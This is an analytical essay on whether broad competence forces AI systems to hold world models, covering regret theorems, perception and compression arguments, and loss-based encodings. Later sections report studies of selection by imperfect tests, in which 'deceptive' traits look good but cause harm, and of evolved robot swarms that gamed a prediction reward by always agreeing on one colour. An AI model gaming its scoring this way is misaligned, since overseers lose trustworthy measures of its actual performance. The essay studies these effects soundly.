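Kulveit and colleagues also predict that prediction error alone would give a model in a closed loop a drive to make the world match its predictions. Suppose a popular model writes in a formulaic style, and its text makes up a tenth of its successor's training data. If the successor's loss is 1 on that text and 2 on everything else, its average loss is 1.9 instead of 2. The older model has made the newer one's input more predictable, but no training step rewarded either model for this. Gradient descent computes how the loss on a given text depends on the weights, and it treats the text as fixed even if an earlier model wrote it.

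A tendency to simplify the world could still spread if developers repeatedly chose lineages for their low loss, but they are perhaps as likely to filter out the formulaic text. Training on a reward does give a model credit for the effects of its outputs, so the model learns to bring about whatever earns the reward, whether or not that makes the world more predictable.

The charge of passivity is much weaker against models that train by acting and seeing the results, as the robot models do. A system that has to choose actions by their consequences benefits from a model of those consequences, so this part of the persistence argument still holds. Pezzulo and colleagues' remaining objection is that an organism's life depends on these interactions. A robot in training can drop a cup hundreds of times, and each time it loses some reward and someone resets the scene. Some enactivists would raise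 the same objection to the free energy principle itself. *The Problem of Meaning* reports their objection that a system could minimise free energy and still not be the source of its own actions. The paper answers that the principle needs enactivism to explain meaning, while enactivism needs the principle to describe agency mathematically.

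## Does competence across many tasks require a world model?

In the persistence argument, an animal's survival is evidence of its competence, but developers can measure an AI system's competence directly. If competence by itself implies a world model, the argument doesn't need survival. Several recent theorems are meant to establish that implication. They apply to any system that does well enough on a wide enough range of tasks, whatever process produced it.

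### Regret

The theorems measure competence by *regret*, which is how far a system falls short of the best possible performance. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, subtract the average utility that a system's policy earns from the average that the best policy would earn. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation. Later work uses a proportion instead:

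δ = 1 − V/V*,

where V is the system's chance of achieving a goal and V* is the best chance that any policy could have. If a robot opens a gate 60% of the time and the best possible robot would open it 80% of the time, δ is 0.25. Low regret doesn't always mean frequent success. A robot that guesses a fair coin toss correctly half the time has zero regret, since no policy could do better.

### Coping with changes to the environment

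Richens and Everitt consider an agent that has to keep making good decisions after someone changes its environment. Suppose a farmer decides each evening whether to bring a cow indoors, before he knows whether the night will be cold. He gains a point if he brings her in on a cold night or leaves her out on a mild one. An observer who doesn't know the probability of a cold night, p, can work it out from the farmer's decisions. The observer tells him that a machine will chill the field with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. The night will then be cold with probability q + (1 − q)p, and a farmer who maximizes his expected points brings the cow in once that probability exceeds one half. If he switches to bringing her in at q = 0.375, p must be 0.2.

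The observer can then add a row of fans that guarantees a north wind. If the farmer now switches at q = 1/6, he is acting as though a north wind raises the chance of a cold night to 0.4. A farmer who had noticed only that the windsock points south on cold nights would mispredict cold nights once someone tied it in that position.

Richens and Everitt prove a general version of this. In almost any environment, an observer who knows the agent's best decision under every mixture of such changes can recover the causal structure behind the agent's utility, meaning which variables affect which and with what probabilities. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable affects how widely the utility varies but not its average. If the agent has a little regret, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the observer may miss weak causal links. Conversely,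 an approximately correct causal model is enough for low regret.

The agent has to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, although it is allowed to know which change has occurred. Its decisions also must not affect the environment. The farmer meets this condition because his decision doesn't affect the weather, but a shivering cow doesn't meet it because she changes the temperature she is regulating. The theorem therefore covers forecasting and diagnosis but not regulation, which is what the persistence argument is about. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to agents that act on their environment, but they don't prove this.

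The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce such an agent. If the training data don't show whether the wind causes the cold, training on them can't reliably produce an agent that copes with the fans.

### Achieving goals with many steps

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that act on an environment with finitely many states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and each possible next state then follows with a fixed probability. They define a world model as an approximate copy of all these *transition probabilities*. Their theorem assumes that the agent sees the current state perfectly and that every state can be reached from every other. Because a dead agent cannot return to an earlier state, the theorem strictly covers only environments in which the agent cannot die. The paper mentions the risk of death just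 once, as a possible reason why an agent would have to succeed at a task without repeated attempts.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and its *depth* is the number of sub-goals. A sub-goal might be to reach a certain state eventually or on the next step. Goals can also offer alternatives, as in one of the paper's examples, where a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The theorem assumes that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. It also assumes that the agent never chooses at random.

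An observer can extract a transition probability from such an agent by offering it a series of bets. Suppose a robot faces a sticky gate that opens on 30% of pushes, and the observer doesn't know this figure.

1. The observer picks a state, an action and a result. Here, the robot is at the closed gate, it pushes, and the gate opens.
2. The observer picks a number of attempts, N, and a threshold, k.
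3. The observer gives the robot an either-or goal. It can flash its left light, make N attempts and have the gate open at most k times, or it can flash its right light, make N attempts and have the gate open more than k times. After each attempt it must return to the closed gate.
4. The observer notes which light the robot flashes.
5. The observer starts with k at zero and raises it by one each time, until the robot switches from "more than k" to "at most k". Call this value k*.
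6. The estimate of the probability is k*/N.
7. The observer repeats all this for every other combination of state, action and result.

The method works because the robot cannot influence how often the gate opens in N attempts and can only bet on the more likely side. With ten attempts, the gate opens at most twice with probability 0.38 and at most three times with probability 0.65. The best robot therefore switches at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 0.3. This matches the gate's true probability exactly, but only by luck. With two attempts, the best robot switches at k = 1, and the estimate is 0.5.

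A robot with some regret may sometimes take the worse bet, but only when the two bets are nearly equal. If δ is 0.2 and there are 100 attempts, it can switch at 29, 30 or 31 and nowhere else. For a transition with true probability P, Richens and colleagues prove in general that

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where n is the goal depth. Each attempt takes two sub-goals and the opening signal takes one, so n = 2N + 1. For the sticky gate, the formula gives these limits:

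| Goal depth | Attempts | Largest error if δ = 0.2 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.36 | no limit |
| 21 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Even a robot that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on long enough goals must encode the probability accurately. Rare events are an exception. For a gate that opens once in a thousand pushes, the error limit at depth 2,001 and δ = 0.2 is about 0.001, as large as the probability itself, so the robot can treat the event as impossible.

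At depth 1 the formula divides by zero, so Richens and colleagues prove a separate theorem about *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals that must come true immediately after their first action. The policy of a perfect myopic agent places no limit on any single transition probability. To open the gate in one action, a robot needs to know whether pushing or pulling is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. It should push whether pushing works 2% or 90% of the time, as long as pulling works less often. That ranking is some knowledge of the gate, but much less than a model.

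This does not rule out world models in language models that learn to predict only the next token. Their training loss depends on the probabilities a model gives, not just on which token it ranks first, so that case needs a different theorem, such as Dalla Riva's result about what minimises the loss.

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction, using a simplified version of these bets, on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For agents that had learned from 10,000 steps of random exploration, the average error was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. For agents that had learned from only 500 steps, it was 0.155 even at depth 600, presumably because they knew little about the environment. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't cover any of these agents, but the extraction still worked fairly well on average. The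 agents already planned with an explicit model, so the experiment shows that the method can find an existing model but doesn't test whether an agent built without one would acquire one.

Competence at many goals also requires less causal knowledge than coping with changes to the environment does. If the wind and the temperature always change together from one state to the next, an agent can achieve any goal without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know that only when someone intervenes on one of them, for example by turning on fans to change the wind.

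### Randomness, averages and memory

Real systems often choose at random, and a language model normally samples its next token. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents, provided that δ is below one half. The observer then looks at which bet the agent favours. If δ is 0.2, the agent must favour the better bet whenever that bet's chance of winning exceeds 62.5%. The limit is one half because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets wins half the time, which is at least half of the best possible rate, without knowing anything about the gate.

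The other unrealistic requirement is that the agent keep its regret low on every goal, when developers mostly know only averages. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that regret is low on average over a specified set of tasks, and still recovers approximate transition probabilities when the agent can see the whole state. But the bound on the average error always includes a term at least as large as the average regret, however long the goals are, whereas in the theorem of Richens and colleagues, longer goals eventually make up for any regret short of total failure. An agent with an average regret of 5% might be perfect on most transitions and very poor on a few.

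Nayebi also considers agents that cannot see the whole state and have to remember what has happened. The result about memory rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many hidden states, actions and observations, and its probabilities don't change over time.
- Each task is a bet on whether some event will follow a given sequence of actions, and placing the bet doesn't affect the environment.
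- The agent's past influences its bets only through its memory.
- The evaluation includes pairs of histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, each with a clear margin.
- The agent's average regret on such pairs is low.

Suppose the robot stands at a closed gate. That morning it saw the farmer either bolt the gate or leave it unbolted, but the gate looks the same either way. A push has a 20% chance of opening the gate if it is bolted and an 80% chance if it is not. If the robot's memory is identical in both cases, it must bet the same way in both, and its average regret over the two is 0.375 however it bets. If such cases make up a tenth of the evaluation, they alone add 0.0375 to the robot's average regret. A robot with lower regret than that must remember something that distinguishes at least some of these cases.

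Nayebi calls such memory belief-like because it preserves distinctions that affect what the agent should expect. It doesn't have to contain probabilities. A simple bet shows only which outcome the agent treats as more likely, and Nayebi proves that even perfect betting can leave the underlying probabilities undetermined. To recover them, an observer has to offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known odds. With ten different lotteries and an average regret of 1%, the typical error in the recovered probabilities is at most 0.15.

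Wentworth reached a similar conclusion by requiring optimal decisions and the smallest possible memory. Nayebi's theorem requires neither, so it doesn't exclude an agent that keeps a complete transcript. A language model with the whole conversation in its context already has such a transcript, so the difficult part is working out what the transcript implies.

### Why a doorstop doesn't qualify

These theorems have much stronger conclusions than the one by Virgo and colleagues. They show that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as holding beliefs, but the beliefs may be as trivial as a doorstop's. The observer chooses what counts as success and which set of safe situations to consider, and different choices lead to different beliefs. The beliefs need not even be about the regulator's real environment. If the same thermostat would work in a barn and in a greenhouse, an observer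 can interpret it as having a model of either.

The results are compatible because they assume different amounts of competence. A doorstop succeeds at one task but can't respond to a request to let the door close, so it doesn't meet the assumption that an agent does well at many goals, some of which call for opposite actions. As the goals become more varied, fewer interpretations remain. Richens and colleagues' bound limits the distance from the true transition probabilities, which don't depend on the observer's preferences.

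Extraction still depends on the observer's vocabulary, because the observer chooses the list of states and actions, and the agent has to be competent at goals described in those terms. A robot that is excellent at judging gates by their sound might fail every goal stated in terms of colour. The extraction would reveal very little, even though the robot has a lot of information about gates.

### Is a recoverable model in use?

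A customer can work out an exchange rate from a shop's price tags in pounds and euros, even if the staff copied each tag from a list and don't know the rate. Similarly, an observer might recover transition probabilities from an agent's policy even if nothing inside the agent represents them. Richens and colleagues accept this limit. Their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan.

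The paper's test environment is small enough to show how an agent could manage without a world model. It has 20 states and 5 actions, which gives 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 100 attempts for each combination, the extraction procedure described above uses about 200,000 bets. The right answer to each bet takes one bit, so an agent could store all the answers in a 25-kilobyte table. It would also need 400 entries listing which action to take in each state to get back to any other. This agent would have no regret on any goal in the procedure, and an observer would recover accurate probabilities from it. But it would never combine those probabilities to choose a route across the field, and it couldn't find a route that avoids sticky gates if asked. Since its table is no use for other tasks, the agent lacks a world model in the sense used here.

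The best reply is that this agent passes only because the procedure uses so few goals. Richens and colleagues formally assume low regret on *every* goal up to a given depth. In their environment a single sub-goal can be any set of the 100 combinations of state and action, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sets. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. No computer could store a separate answer for each goal. An agent competent at all of them would have to work out its answers from a much smaller body of information that applies to many goals. The 2,000 transition probabilities would be enough, and whatever the agent used instead would have to serve much the same purpose.

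I find this reply persuasive for an agent with such broad competence, but it assumes that the agent's memory is limited and that its competence extends far beyond the goals needed for extraction, and neither premise is in the theorem. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof needs only a small subset of the goals, and Cifuentes reduces the requirement further, to goals that combine just two alternatives. Requiring fewer goals makes it easier to establish that a model is recoverable, but it also makes it easier for an agent to achieve those goals with stored answers. An agent with limited memory could also use a patchwork of rules, each of which covers many goals and fails on some.

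Nayebi's result about memory is less open to the objection. If the agent's bets depend on the past only through its memory, and it bets differently after seeing the farmer bolt the gate, then the difference in its memory changes its bet, so the agent uses that distinction. But this concerns the agent's information about the gate's present state, and doesn't show that the agent has a reusable model of how gates behave.

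To find out whether a system uses a model of its environment, researchers can look for a model inside the system, alter that model, and check whether the system's behaviour changes to match. Richens and colleagues warn that this test risks circular reasoning, because a system that responded correctly to every such alteration would need a causal model to begin with. The risk seems small as long as researchers test whether the system responds correctly instead of assuming that it will.

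### What developers would have to score

The model that these theorems imply depends on the tasks. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly notes that a model needs to reproduce only the properties of reality that are relevant to its purpose. Nayebi states that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw a distinction that its tasks never test. Developers who wanted to rely on the theorems would therefore have to choose their tasks carefully.

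For competence to require a world model, the tasks would need to include many goals in the same environment, some of them long enough that early actions affect later options. The best choice would have to depend on how likely various outcomes are and differ between tasks. For example, a coding agent whose test fails intermittently can run it again or look for a bug. If looking for a bug is always right, a habit is enough. The tasks should also include situations that look alike but call for different actions because of something that happened earlier. For Richens and Everitt's theorem to imply that the agent has a causal model, developers would have to change the environment in many ways and check that the agent still performs well.

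They would also have to measure regret, which is harder than measuring success because it requires knowing the best possible result. If the tasks are sound, a system that succeeds 90% of the time has a regret of at most 10%, since no policy can succeed more than 100% of the time. But a success rate of 40% could mean either large regret or very hard tasks. If the tests are faulty, as many in SWE-bench Pro were, even the success rate is unreliable.

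Current training meets these conditions unevenly. Pre-training covers a very wide variety of text but doesn't train the model to pursue goals, so these theorems hardly apply to it. Training on users' ratings rewards approval, so it mainly tests what a model has learned about users.

Training on programming tasks comes closest. The tasks have several steps, the model's earlier actions change the files it works on later, and a sound test checks the result. But coverage matters a lot, and SWE-bench Verified has only about 42 problems per software project, whereas the extraction in a toy environment of 20 states used about 200,000 bets. Companies presumably train on many more tasks than any public benchmark contains, and a system can learn a useful model from far fewer tasks than a proof requires. Still, outsiders can't check whether those tasks are varied enough. Even if they are, they mostly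 involve software, so competence at them is evidence for a model of files, programs and tests, but little evidence about whether the system could do a physical task such as keeping a cow warm.

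## Which distinctions does a score preserve, and which does it discard?

A model that learns only from programming tasks does not need to distinguish a cold wind from a mild one. Perception researchers have long disputed a similar point, whether natural selection gives animals accurate perceptions or merely useful ones.

### Payoff and truth in animal perception

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue that selection shapes perception to track payoff rather than truth. Their best-known argument, "fitness beats truth", is a mathematical model. *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (Worden, 2024) describes and criticises it. In the model, two animals compete for territories and receive the same imperfect information about how much food each territory contains. An animal must eat everything in the territory it takes, and too much can be as bad as too little. The "truth"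 animal works out the most likely amount of food in each territory and chooses the one where that amount suits it best. The "fitness" animal averages the payoff over all possible amounts, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the territory with the highest average.

Suppose three units of clover are worth 10 points to a cow, two or four units are worth 6, and one or five are worth nothing. One field has three units with probability 0.4, one with probability 0.3 and five with probability 0.3. A second field has two units with probability 0.6 and four with probability 0.4. The truth cow chooses the first field because its most likely amount, three units, is worth the most, and she gets 4 points on average. The fitness cow chooses the second and gets 6. Over the generations, fitness cows drive truth cows to extinction.

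But the fitness cow knows at least as much about the fields as her rival. She uses the probability of every amount, while her rival acts only on the most likely one. The model is therefore stronger evidence against acting on a single best guess than against modelling the world.

Hoffman's group also argues, more convincingly, that payoffs seldom have the same structure as the things that produce them. The payoff from clover peaks at three units and is the same at two and four, so a cow that perceived only payoffs could not tell those two amounts apart. If five different payoffs were matched at random with five amounts, the payoff would rise or fall steadily with the amount in only 2 of the 120 possible orders. Real payoffs are not random, but many peak in the middle. But a cow that decides only whether to graze loses nothing by confusing two units with four.

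She does lose something if she also has to decide how long to graze. Worden makes this objection more generally, arguing that fitness beats truth only where an animal has few and simple choices, because a short cut can then give the right action. Vision guides many complicated movements that all depend on where things are, and no single short cut works for all of them. He also proposes that the selection pressure to get a choice right is proportional to how often an animal makes it and how much a mistake harms the animal. For example, male jewel beetles may keep trying to mate with beer bottles if they rarely meet them.

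In 2022 the psychologist Marlene Berke and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from simulations. Dalla Riva reports that selection on many tasks reversed Hoffman's result and favoured accurate perception. According to *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026), this reversal occurs only when the animal uses one representation for several independent tasks and cannot adjust it to its current goal.

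Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues also use a small example to show why the number of tasks matters. It has four equally likely states, which could be a cold or mild wind combined with an open or shut gate. The cow may have to decide whether to take shelter, which depends only on the wind, or whether to walk to the next field, which depends only on the gate.

| What the cow can tell apart | Information kept | Right about shelter | Right about the gate |
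|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 50% | 50% |
| Cold from mild | 1 bit | 100% | 50% |
| Open from shut, and cold from mild only when the gate is open | 1.5 bits | 75% | 100% |
| All four states | 2 bits | 100% | 100% |

If shelter is the only task, a cow that keeps one bit does better than a cow that keeps one and a half, because her one bit is the one relevant to shelter. If both tasks matter, only a cow that distinguishes all four states is always right. If distinctions require no resources, adding another can never lower the best accuracy an animal could achieve.

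Real animals do need resources to maintain distinctions. In *The evolution of lossy compression*, Marzen and DeDeo (2015) add the average harm from an organism's errors to a penalty for each bit of information it keeps. To keep this total low, the organism should merge states when confusing them does little harm. It can put lions and tigers in one category, but it should not put tigers and bushes together. In their simulations, an organism that tolerated 1% of the average harm from random guessing could reduce hundreds of states to a few dozen categories. For one common distribution of harm across errors, it would never need more than 6.6 bits, or about 100 categories, however many states the environment had. The number of categories has to keep growing with the number of states only if every confusion does at least some minimum harm and the organism needs to keep its average harm below that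 minimum.

A deployed language model resembles the animals in Berke's simulations more than those in Hoffman's, because it uses the same weights for every prompt. This is true even of "mixture-of-experts" models, which send different inputs through different parts of the network, because the weights that choose the route are also fixed. If developers train a separate copy for each task, the tasks no longer share weights, and Dalla Riva points out that Hoffman's argument then applies to each copy separately.

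### What it costs to merge two states

Dalla Riva turns these ideas into a theorem about the usual training loss of a language model. Let W be the state of the world, C the text so far and Y the next token. An *encoding* sorts the possible states into groups, and X is the group that contains the actual state. The lowest average loss that any predictor can achieve with that encoding is

best loss = H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X).

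H(Y | C, W) is the uncertainty about the next token that would remain even if the predictor were given the exact state, because people can continue the same text in different ways. No model can remove this uncertainty. I(Y; W | C, X) is the penalty for merging states. It measures how much the exact state would reduce uncertainty about the next token once the text and the group are given.

The penalty arises because a predictor that cannot distinguish two states has to give the same prediction in both. Its best choice is the average of the two correct predictions, weighted by how likely each state is. The penalty is the average extra loss from this compromise, a quantity called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero only when all the states in each group have the same correct prediction in practically every context that occurs in training.

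Suppose a farm gate is equally likely to open outwards or inwards, and only one phrase in the training text gives any clue. After "to open the gate, you have to", the next word is "push" with probability 0.9 if the gate opens outwards and 0.1 if it opens inwards. Otherwise it is "pull". A model that tells the two states apart has an average loss here of

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits.

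A model that merges the states has to give each word a probability of one half, so its loss is 1 bit. Merging the states raises the loss by 0.53 bits in this context and doesn't change it anywhere else. If the context makes up 1% of the training data, the average loss rises by only 0.0053 bits per token.

That is still more than zero, so a model with the lowest possible loss would keep the distinction. To see what happens when distinctions have a price, Dalla Riva adds a term to the loss, much as Marzen and DeDeo do for organisms:

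total = best loss + β × H(X).

H(X) is the amount of information about the state that the encoding keeps, and β is the penalty per bit. Keeping two equally likely states apart takes one bit, so merging the two gate states lowers the penalty by β, but it also adds 0.0053 to the loss. The better encoding therefore keeps which way the gate opens if β is below 0.0053. If β is 0.01, merging lowers the penalty by more than it adds to the loss, so the better encoding discards that information.

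The general rule for splitting a group into two parts, A and B, is to do so when

average divergence between A and B > β × h(λ),

where λ is A's share of the group's probability and h(λ) is the entropy of the split, which is 1 bit for two equal halves. How common the whole group is makes no difference, because a rarer group reduces the benefit and the cost of the split by the same factor. An uneven split does make a difference. If only one gate in a hundred opened inwards, the highest price at which the distinction survives would fall from 0.0053 to about 0.0031. But the share of contexts that reveal the difference matters much more. If that share fell from 1% to 0.01%, the highest price would fall a hundredfold.

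This is close to Worden's rule for animals, with the frequency of a context in place of the frequency of a choice. The phrase about the gate corresponds to the beer bottles in the beetle example. A low average loss can also hide errors, since a developer would probably not notice a rise of 0.0053 bits, although the model would be wrong about half the gates.

Dalla Riva uses the penalty in this total to represent a preference for simplicity. He doesn't claim that gradient descent minimises the total, and it is an open question whether ordinary training has such a preference and how strong it is. He also mentions that a real network may store a weak distinction in a noisy form that is hard for later layers to use, rather than drop it entirely.

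If training did reach the lowest loss with the simplest possible encoding, any two models trained on the same mixture of contexts would sort the states into the same groups. They might still represent the similarities between those groups differently. Making the models larger wouldn't change which distinctions they had to keep, but broader training data could.

He checked the formulas on texts that exist in several languages, treating each language as a state of the world. In one test, he calculated the exact best encoding from the texts' statistics while raising the penalty. The languages merged as the splitting rule predicted at every step for Dante's *Commedia*, and with one exception for the *Communist Manifesto*. These tests confirm the mathematics but involve no trained network. He also trained small networks on English, French and German. Their loss was higher on Italian and Finnish,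 and highest on the Voynich manuscript, a text in an unknown script. Disagreement among the networks increased in the same order. The theory predicts these results, but almost any account of learning would too.

The theorem supports only part of the substitution claim. It connects a score that developers use with the distinctions a model makes between states of the world. But Dalla Riva defines a model's encoding by its outputs, so two states count as distinct whenever the model responds differently to them. A model could do this with a separate learned response for each state, without representing how one state leads to another. The model also has to infer the state from text, whereas the theorem assumes an encoding that already sorts states correctly. Like Conant and Ashby's theorem, it describes an optimum that training may not reach.

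A model can keep a distinction and still answer wrongly because it fails to use it. Dalla Riva separates this loss from the penalty for merging states. Letting the model write out intermediate steps can reduce the first loss. But if its weights lead to the same output for two states whatever the surrounding prompt, no prompt can make it tell them apart. This follows almost directly from his definitions, and it means that a developer who wants that distinction has to change the training.

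### How a second score can restore a distinction

Developers also judge models by benchmarks and users' reactions, which can depend on distinctions that matter little for predicting text. A proof's validity may affect only a few of its tokens, but it determines whether the proof is useful. Conversely, small differences in spelling affect text prediction but hardly change most benchmark scores.

A second score can act on a model in two ways. Developers can choose which models to keep and build on by their benchmark results, which favours lineages that make the relevant distinctions if later models inherit enough from earlier ones. They can also add tasks like those in the benchmark to the training data. If a share α of the training contexts comes from the new tasks, the average benefit of a distinction becomes

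(1 − α) × old benefit + α × benefit on the new tasks.

In the farm gate example, with a threshold of 0.02 per bit, the model drops the distinction because it is worth only 0.0053 on the original data. If half the contexts in the new material are about which way to move the gate, the distinction is worth 0.27 on that material, and it becomes worth keeping once the new material makes up about 6% of the mixture. A fairly small amount of relevant data can therefore restore a distinction that was worth too little on a very large body of text.

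The new material also reduces the share of the old contexts. By the formula, the value of a distinction that the new tasks never test would fall from 0.021 to just under 0.02, which is less than the penalty for keeping it. Dalla Riva proves that mixing in new tasks never makes the lowest possible loss compatible with merging states that the old data distinguished, but that result assumes there is no penalty for keeping distinctions. With a penalty, training for a benchmark could remove some distinctions as it restores others.

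Dalla Riva tested the idea with very small language models trained on code in Lisp, a programming language that relies heavily on nested brackets. He kept the brackets in a varying share of the training code and removed them from the rest. No training example was labelled for whether its brackets matched. He then shuffled the brackets in real code among their positions and measured how much less predictable the code became for the model. A score near zero means the model does not distinguish the shuffled code from the original.

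The score was −0.002 when none of the training code had brackets, 0.46 when a tenth of it did, and 0.78 when all of it did, so the first tenth produced more than half of the full effect. Dalla Riva then let a population of training recipes evolve, choosing parents by this score. Over 25 generations, the average share of code with brackets rose from 0.47 to 0.89. Selection acted on the recipe, and ordinary training on the resulting mixture produced the sensitivity to brackets.

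In a related experiment, the added training data included a marker for whether the brackets matched, and the test measured how well the model predicted that marker. The loss on the marker fell from 25.6 with none of this data to 0.19 with only this data, and selection raised the data's average share from 0.46 to 0.92. This is weaker evidence, since the models were learning the answers to the test directly.

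These results come from tiny models in a preprint, and Dalla Riva presents them as a check on the theory, not as a measurement of commercial systems. Even the experiment without labels does not establish what the models learned. In Lisp, an opening bracket usually comes directly before a word and a closing bracket directly after one. Shuffling the brackets breaks this pattern as well as the nesting, so a model that had learned only this pattern would also assign the shuffled code a lower probability. It would score well without tracking how many brackets were open. A better test would use code with a single missing bracket far from the place where it is needed.

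### Selection by an imperfect test

The second score helps only if it depends on the distinctions that matter. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) studies what happens when a test separates good traits from bad ones imperfectly. Each simulated "model" is a collection of "beliefs", not a language model, and each belief has one number for how good it looks on a test and another for how much good it actually does. Models that do well on the test leave more copies in the next generation. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it looks good but does harm, whether or not anything intends to deceive.

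In the simplest version, both numbers follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ. Before any selection, the deceptive share is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π,

which is 25% when the test is unrelated to true value and still about 10% when the correlation is 0.8. With no correlation, selection raised the share to 35%. It removed beliefs that looked bad, whether they did good or harm, so the harmful ones that looked good took up more of what was left. With a perfect correlation, the share fell to zero.

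The final test scores stayed between 0.39 and 0.43 over the whole range of correlations, while the average true value rose from about zero to 0.40. A developer could not tell from the winning models' scores whether the test was any good. The coding benchmarks that rejected correct answers had the same problem, because a rising pass rate did not reveal the fault.

Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters: benign ones that looked good, harmful ones that looked equally good, and neutral ones that looked mediocre. When 10% of the initial beliefs came from the harmful cluster, about 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Comparing these figures overstates the increase, because the 10% counts only beliefs drawn from the harmful cluster, while the 32% counts every belief that looked good and did harm, whichever cluster it came from. If the other 90% had been split equally between the benign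 and neutral clusters, removing every neutral belief would have raised the harmful cluster's share only to about 18%, so some of the other deceptive beliefs must have been present from the start. When half the initial beliefs came from the harmful cluster, the final deceptive share was only slightly higher, at 55%.

The direction of the effect is easier to trust than its size. The test gives benign and harmful beliefs the same average score, so selection favors neither. It removes the neutral beliefs, and the other two clusters divide the share those beliefs held. In Dalla Riva's terms, the test separates neutral beliefs from harmful ones but merges harmful beliefs with benign ones.

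Stronger selection by the same test had little effect on the outcome. In the simplest version, the final deceptive share stayed between 19% and 21% at every strength Eicher tried, although the population settled on its final beliefs much sooner when selection was strong. With three clusters, the average true value stayed slightly below zero. These populations had no mutations, so selection could only choose among the sets of beliefs present at the start.

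Mutation gave selection more variation to act on. Under the strongest selection, mutation raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96, but true value did not improve. With mutation, true value was slightly lower under the strongest selection (−0.083) than under the weakest (−0.058).

Eicher also tried improving the test. Gradually raising the correlation between test score and true value reduced the deceptive share by about 4 percentage points, but it also lowered the average score by 0.10. A company that judged its progress by the score would have seen the better test as a setback. Adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when done on its own. Combining both measures with mutation worked best, reducing the deceptive share by almost 9 points, raising true value by 0.12 and leaving the score about the same. He did not test the measures in pairs, so the experiment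 doesn't show whether all three are necessary.

The simulation treats beliefs as independent, and Eicher chose how their scores and values were distributed, so none of the percentages carries over to real developers. But stronger selection fails to help for a more general reason, which is that relying more heavily on a test will not separate two traits that get the same score.

### Robots that made their world easy to predict

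The models in Eicher's simulation cannot influence the questions they answer. A system that can influence what it is scored on may be able to make a distinction unnecessary. *Evolution of Collective Decision-Making Mechanisms for Collective Perception* (Kaiser, Potten and Hamann, 2023) reports a clear case.

In one simulation, a swarm of 20 small robots had to agree on which colour was more common on a floor of black and white tiles, about two thirds of which were one colour. Each robot could sense the colour beneath it, form an opinion and broadcast it to its neighbours. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the small neural network that chose the opinion, and tested every candidate network on six floors, three mostly black and three mostly white.

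When Kaiser and colleagues rewarded correct opinions, the typical winning network led the swarm to the right answer every time, in about 91 seconds. They then tried a reward that depended only on how accurately each robot predicted its own next sensor readings: the share of its neighbours that favoured white, the number of messages it would receive and the colour of the floor. Each robot had an additional network to make these predictions. They hoped this reward would speed up decisions, since a swarm that agrees is easy to predict.

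The swarms agreed faster, in about 41 seconds, but they were right only half the time. In some evolved swarms every robot always chose black, and in the others always white, whatever the floor looked like. This made the neighbours' opinions trivial to predict, and the number of messages was also easy to predict because it was nearly always at its maximum. Only the floor sensor's readings still depended on which colour was more common, and the prediction networks adapted to them. The prediction networks therefore preserved the distinction between a mostly black and a mostly white floor, which was necessary for accurate prediction, while the networks that chose the opinion lost it.

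Kulveit and colleagues had expected prediction error to have a similar effect on a language model whose outputs affect its later inputs. The robot experiment shows that selection can produce the effect without any robot planning it. This was possible because the robots generated part of what they had to predict and the evolutionary algorithm rewarded them for the result. Pre-training on fixed text meets neither condition, but training on a reward may meet both.

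Kaiser and colleagues largely solved the problem by combining the two rewards, so that a swarm that agreed on the wrong colour lost half of its prediction reward. The typical winning network then reached the right answer again. But on these floors, two of the ten winning networks never brought their swarm to agreement, and the combined reward was not clearly better than rewarding correct opinions alone.

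## What have experiments found inside trained models?

It was easy to see what the robot swarms had lost, because they chose the wrong colour half the time. A network that always gives the right answer is harder to assess, because it may have either a world model or a collection of shortcuts that covers every situation it has been tested on. Researchers therefore look inside the network or give it a new task.

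### Probing, intervention and transfer

Suppose a robot's network has learned to open farm gates, including gates it saw the farmer bolt earlier. *Probing* checks whether the network has information about the bolt. Researchers record its *activations*, the numbers its units compute as it runs, and train a small separate program to predict from them whether the gate is bolted. An *intervention* checks whether the network uses the information. Researchers replace the activations from a bolted case with those from an unbolted one and see whether the robot now pushes the gate. A *transfer* test checks whether the information is useful for other tasks. Researchers give the network a few examples of a new task, such as predicting which fields a loose dog could enter, and see whether it generalises from the state of the bolt or from something irrelevant, such as the colour of the gate.

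All three methods can mislead. A network computes its activations from its input, so a powerful enough probe could work out the state of the bolt from them even if the network never did. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, often *linear* ones, which only take a weighted sum of the activations. But simple probes can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form. A successful intervention shows that the network uses the information on the task tested, but not whether it does so on other tasks. A failed transfer test may mean that the network lacks the information, or only that it needed more examples to learn to use it.

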